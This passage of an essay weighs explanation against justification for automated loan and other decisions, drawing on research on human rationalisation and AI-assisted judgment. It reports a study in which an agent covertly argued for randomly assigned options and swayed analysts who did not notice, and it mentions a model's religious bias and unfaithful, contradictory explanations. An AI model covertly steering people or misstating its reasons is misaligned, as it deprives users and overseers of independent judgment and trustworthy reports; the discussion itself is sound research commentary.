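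In 2023, Babic and Cohen replied with an example of two pilots flying one behind the other. The lead pilot slows down because of cloud but says the gap between the aircraft had grown too large. Either would be a good reason to slow down. But the next time they meet cloud, the second pilot won't expect the leader to slow, and they may crash. Similarly, a refused applicant needs the actual reason to decide what to change before applying again.

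The same two scholars have since moved closer to Hadfield. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people affected by automated decisions need a right to a justification rather than to an explanation. Part of their argument is practical, since nobody can yet read the motivating reasons out of a very large model, and simple models are hard to build for text and images. They also argue that trust doesn't depend on understanding. Doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully knowing how it works, while people would stop trusting a perfectly transparent system for allocating organs if it marked down anyone who drove a red sports car.

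Babic and colleagues' main analogy is an appeal court. An appeal judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but reviews the quality of the reasons in the judgment, not the motives behind them. Similarly, they would have people assess an automated decision by whether its expected benefits and harms are ethically acceptable. They don't want a machine to write the justification, because they regard moral reasoning as a human task.

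Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, make a similar distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it, and argue that people will accept automated decisions only if they find them justified. They also note that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires justification by that name.

They use a credit-scoring example to illustrate kinds of explanation. A model gives an applicant with a low income, a steady job and two recent defaults a risk score:

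0.4 (starting value) + 0.2 (income) + 0.3 (defaults) − 0.1 (job) = 0.8

The score is above the bank's limit, so the bank refuses the loan. The sum shows that the defaults were the largest factor, but not why two defaults should count three times as much as a steady job. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to defend that weighting, for instance with evidence of how often such borrowers repay.

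This is a good argument for requiring a justification in addition to an explanation, but a weaker one for replacing the explanation, because the applicant needs to see the calculation to know which weighting to question.

### What justification misses

Decisions can discriminate even when the justification given for each one is sound. Babic and Cohen's 2023 article describes a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and writes each time that the defendant showed no remorse. Lack of remorse may be an acceptable reason for a longer sentence, but this judge never uses it against white defendants.

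A lender's model could behave in the same way. Suppose 100 applicants from a religious minority and 100 others all have debts above 40% of their income, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The model refuses 90 of the minority applicants and 60 of the others. All 150 refusal letters state "Your debts exceed 40% of your income", which is true and is a respectable reason for a bank to give. But about 30 of the 90 refused minority applicants would have got the loan if religion had played no part, and the letters don't show which 30.

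Babic and colleagues can answer that justification covers the pattern of outcomes as well as single decisions. In their example, an algorithm ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney and puts 50 white patients, all in their fifties and in poor health, ahead of 50 Black patients, all in their twenties and in good health. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify that ranking, and people can object to it without looking inside the algorithm.

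Real differences are usually smaller. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues found a religious gap of only 3.7 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. If about half of all applicants get loans, a bank would need roughly 2,900 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size in its ordinary decisions. It would also have to record applicants' religion and separate its effect from those of income and debt. Changing only the religion in otherwise identical files, as the researchers did, is a much more direct test.

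Babic and colleagues' own account also depends on causes more than they acknowledge. They suggest that society may hold that race or religion should never enter the decision, whatever the consequences. Whether a bank has kept that commitment depends on what influenced its model. They concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal court, and a hidden penalty for religion is more like a bribe than a difference in judges' temperaments.

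Clinical trials can establish that paracetamol relieves pain, even if nobody knows how, because they compare people who take it with similar people who don't. Rerunning a loan model with a different postcode gives the same kind of evidence about what affects its decisions. A bank can reasonably say that it doesn't understand its model's internal workings, but it should still test which facts change the model's decisions.

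### The comparison with people

A common defence of opaque models is that people can't reliably explain their own decisions either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost all denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people base their explanations mainly on shared ideas about what usually causes such choices, so their accounts tend to be right when the real cause is obvious. Language models seem to do something similar, since another model's explanations helped observers almost as much as a model's own.

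*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an experiment at the AI company Anthropic that tested this on professionals. Fifty analysts used the AI agent Claude Code to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme. They made four analytical choices and then a recommendation. Each choice had two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know that it had been told to take a side.

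The analysts sided with the agent in 86% of the analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected if it had no effect. Analysts who had already taken the other side switched in 60% of cases, according to Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*. The researchers could predict 82% of the final recommendations from the coin flips alone, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

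These justifications may have been partly faithful. If an argument for measuring yield per hectare persuaded an analyst, repeating it truthfully explains why they chose that measure, though it leaves out where the argument came from. The researchers can't tell how many analysts were persuaded and how many just went along. They also asked analysts to justify their choices, not to list their influences, and people who justify a choice don't usually name whoever suggested it. Tests that count a model's failure to mention a hint as an omission have the same weakness.

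The effect on the choices themselves is large enough to be convincing even with 50 people, but people may defer less to the agent in ordinary work. Wright notes that the analysts had no farming experience, and seasoned farmers might have been less willing to follow the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

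The result gives banks a reason to be cautious about relying on a human reviewer. An officer who reads the model's recommendation before writing their own reasons for refusing an application may repeat the model's reasons without realising it. If so, the applicant has not received an independent judgement, even though a person signed the letter.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, examines the charge that critics hold machines to a double standard. According to this argument, people often misstate the causes of their decisions and others still accept their explanations, so it is unfair to demand an exact causal account from a machine, and a plausible explanation after the fact should be enough. Its supporters cite experiments in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice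 the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

Peters replies that people's explanations can become true after they give them. In follow-up experiments, participants who had defended the wrong photograph kept choosing that face. People who had been misled about their own political views still held the new views a week later, especially if they had given reasons for them. Someone who gives a reason tends to act on it, partly because others will criticise them if they don't. A separate program that explains a model's decision has no such effect on the model.

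The photograph experiments support this, but they also show its limits. Participants committed themselves to a reason that had played no part in their first choice. If an officer refuses an applicant because of their postcode but cites their debts as the reason, the officer may then judge later applicants by their debts. That is fairer to the later applicants but does nothing for the first. Peters also infers from how seldom people accuse each other of inconsistency that human explanations are mostly reliable. This is weak evidence, since a refused applicant almost never sees how the officer treated anyone else.

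The better reply to the double-standard charge is that other people can do more about a bad explanation from a person than about one from a model. A manager can question an officer, compare the answers with earlier decisions, and discipline or retrain the officer if the answers don't hold up. Anyone can question a language model too, but its answers may be no more faithful than its first explanation, and it doesn't risk losing a job. Responsibility therefore has to stay with the people who chose the model and act on its output.

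There is also good reason to demand more accurate explanations of machines' decisions than of people's. Babic and Cohen argue that the law can't require judges to report their true motives, because people often don't know them, but that it can require the true reasons for a decision made by a model simple enough to inspect. Large language models aren't that simple, but a bank can test them in ways that it can't test a person. It can rerun a model without an applicant's postcode, whereas an officer who has read the postcode can't forget it and decide afresh.

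### What explanations do to their readers

An explanation can mislead both the applicant and the officer who relies on it. In the first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the computer scientists Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual pattern puzzles. The participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a model's answer, and then saw an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation did not improve accuracy, which was then 48.8%, but it raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

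In a second study on puzzles and a third on logic questions from the American law-school admission test, the researchers chose questions so that the model answered six out of ten correctly. Each group of 20 people saw a different kind of help. A correction here means that a person rejected the model's wrong answer and found the right one.

| Shown with the model's answer | Puzzles: wrong answers corrected | Puzzles: right answers accepted | Logic: wrong answers corrected | Logic: right answers accepted |
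|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model's explanation | 16.2% | 84.2% | 47.5% | 89.2% |
| Probabilities for every option | 37.5% | 75.8% | 35.0% | 55.0% |

On the puzzles, people who saw a fluent explanation corrected about 13 errors out of 80, compared with 30 out of 80 for people who saw probabilities. But the differences between the four kinds of help were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The explanations also came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities with answers from a different model, so one group's errors may have been easier to spot. And a list of probabilities shows the model's second choice, which could lead people to the right answer without helping them judge its first choice.

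Explanations did best on the logic questions. People who saw only the model's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors and scored 48.5% overall. With explanations, they scored 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. One likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question, whereas a description of shapes is harder to follow. Even with explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the errors.

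Other recent studies suggest that an explanation's content matters more than its presence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. By contrast, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Fewer people outperformed the model when its explanations were persuasive. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) welcomed explanations and spent time looking at them, but accepted about as much of the system's advice as before.

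Some people use explanations to find mistakes. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), one participant reported spotting errors in the system's logic by reading them. An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help someone find a mistake. If a model writes that an applicant earns £24,000 and the payslips show £34,000, the officer has found an error, whether or not that figure caused the refusal. A bank should therefore ask for explanations that cite specific pages and figures, and should not treat an officer's satisfaction with the explanations as evidence that they work.

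### Reasons that others can check

The best argument for keeping a duty to give reasons is that people can test a stated reason without knowing where it came from. Babic and colleagues accept that decision-makers can invent a justification, but point out that requiring one forces them to say something others can scrutinise. A prosecutor, for example, has to name the crime and show that each element of it is present. The defence can attack that case without knowing why the prosecutor chose to bring it.

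A bank that explains why it refused a loan gives the applicant something to disprove, which a bare refusal does not. Suppose the bank's letter says "your debts exceed 40% of your income". The applicant can show that the bank counted a loan they have already repaid, or that a colleague with higher debts was approved. They can also argue that 40% is an unreasonable limit. If they disprove the reason, the bank has to reconsider or give another one, and a bank that keeps changing its reasons gives a court or regulator grounds for suspicion.

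Babic and Cohen use the example of a racist judge to attack insincere reasons, but it also supports this argument. Without written reasons, an investigator could see that Black defendants got longer sentences but might attribute this to differences between their crimes. Because the judge had to give written reasons, the investigator can also see that the judge held a lack of remorse against Black defendants only. Claude Sonnet 4's contradictory reasons about identical debts were useful evidence in the same way.

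One objection, which Babic and colleagues recognise when they compare such justifications to an opiate, is that reasons may pacify people who ought to complain. An applicant who finds "income too low" convincing may never ask about anything else in the file. The bank can reduce this risk by stating what kind of reason it is giving. If it writes, "We tested your file, and the old default made the difference," the applicant knows what to correct. If it writes, "We have not tested what made the difference, but we stand by the refusal because your debts exceed 40% of your income," the applicant can contest that reason but has no promise that lower debts would bring approval. The second letter would not satisfy a law that requires the actual reasons for a refusal, but it is more honest than presenting the 40% limit as the cause.

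Finding a pattern also requires comparing many letters, and an applicant normally sees only one. A duty to give reasons will therefore expose selective reasons only if the bank also has to keep its letters and let a regulator or an independent auditor compare them.
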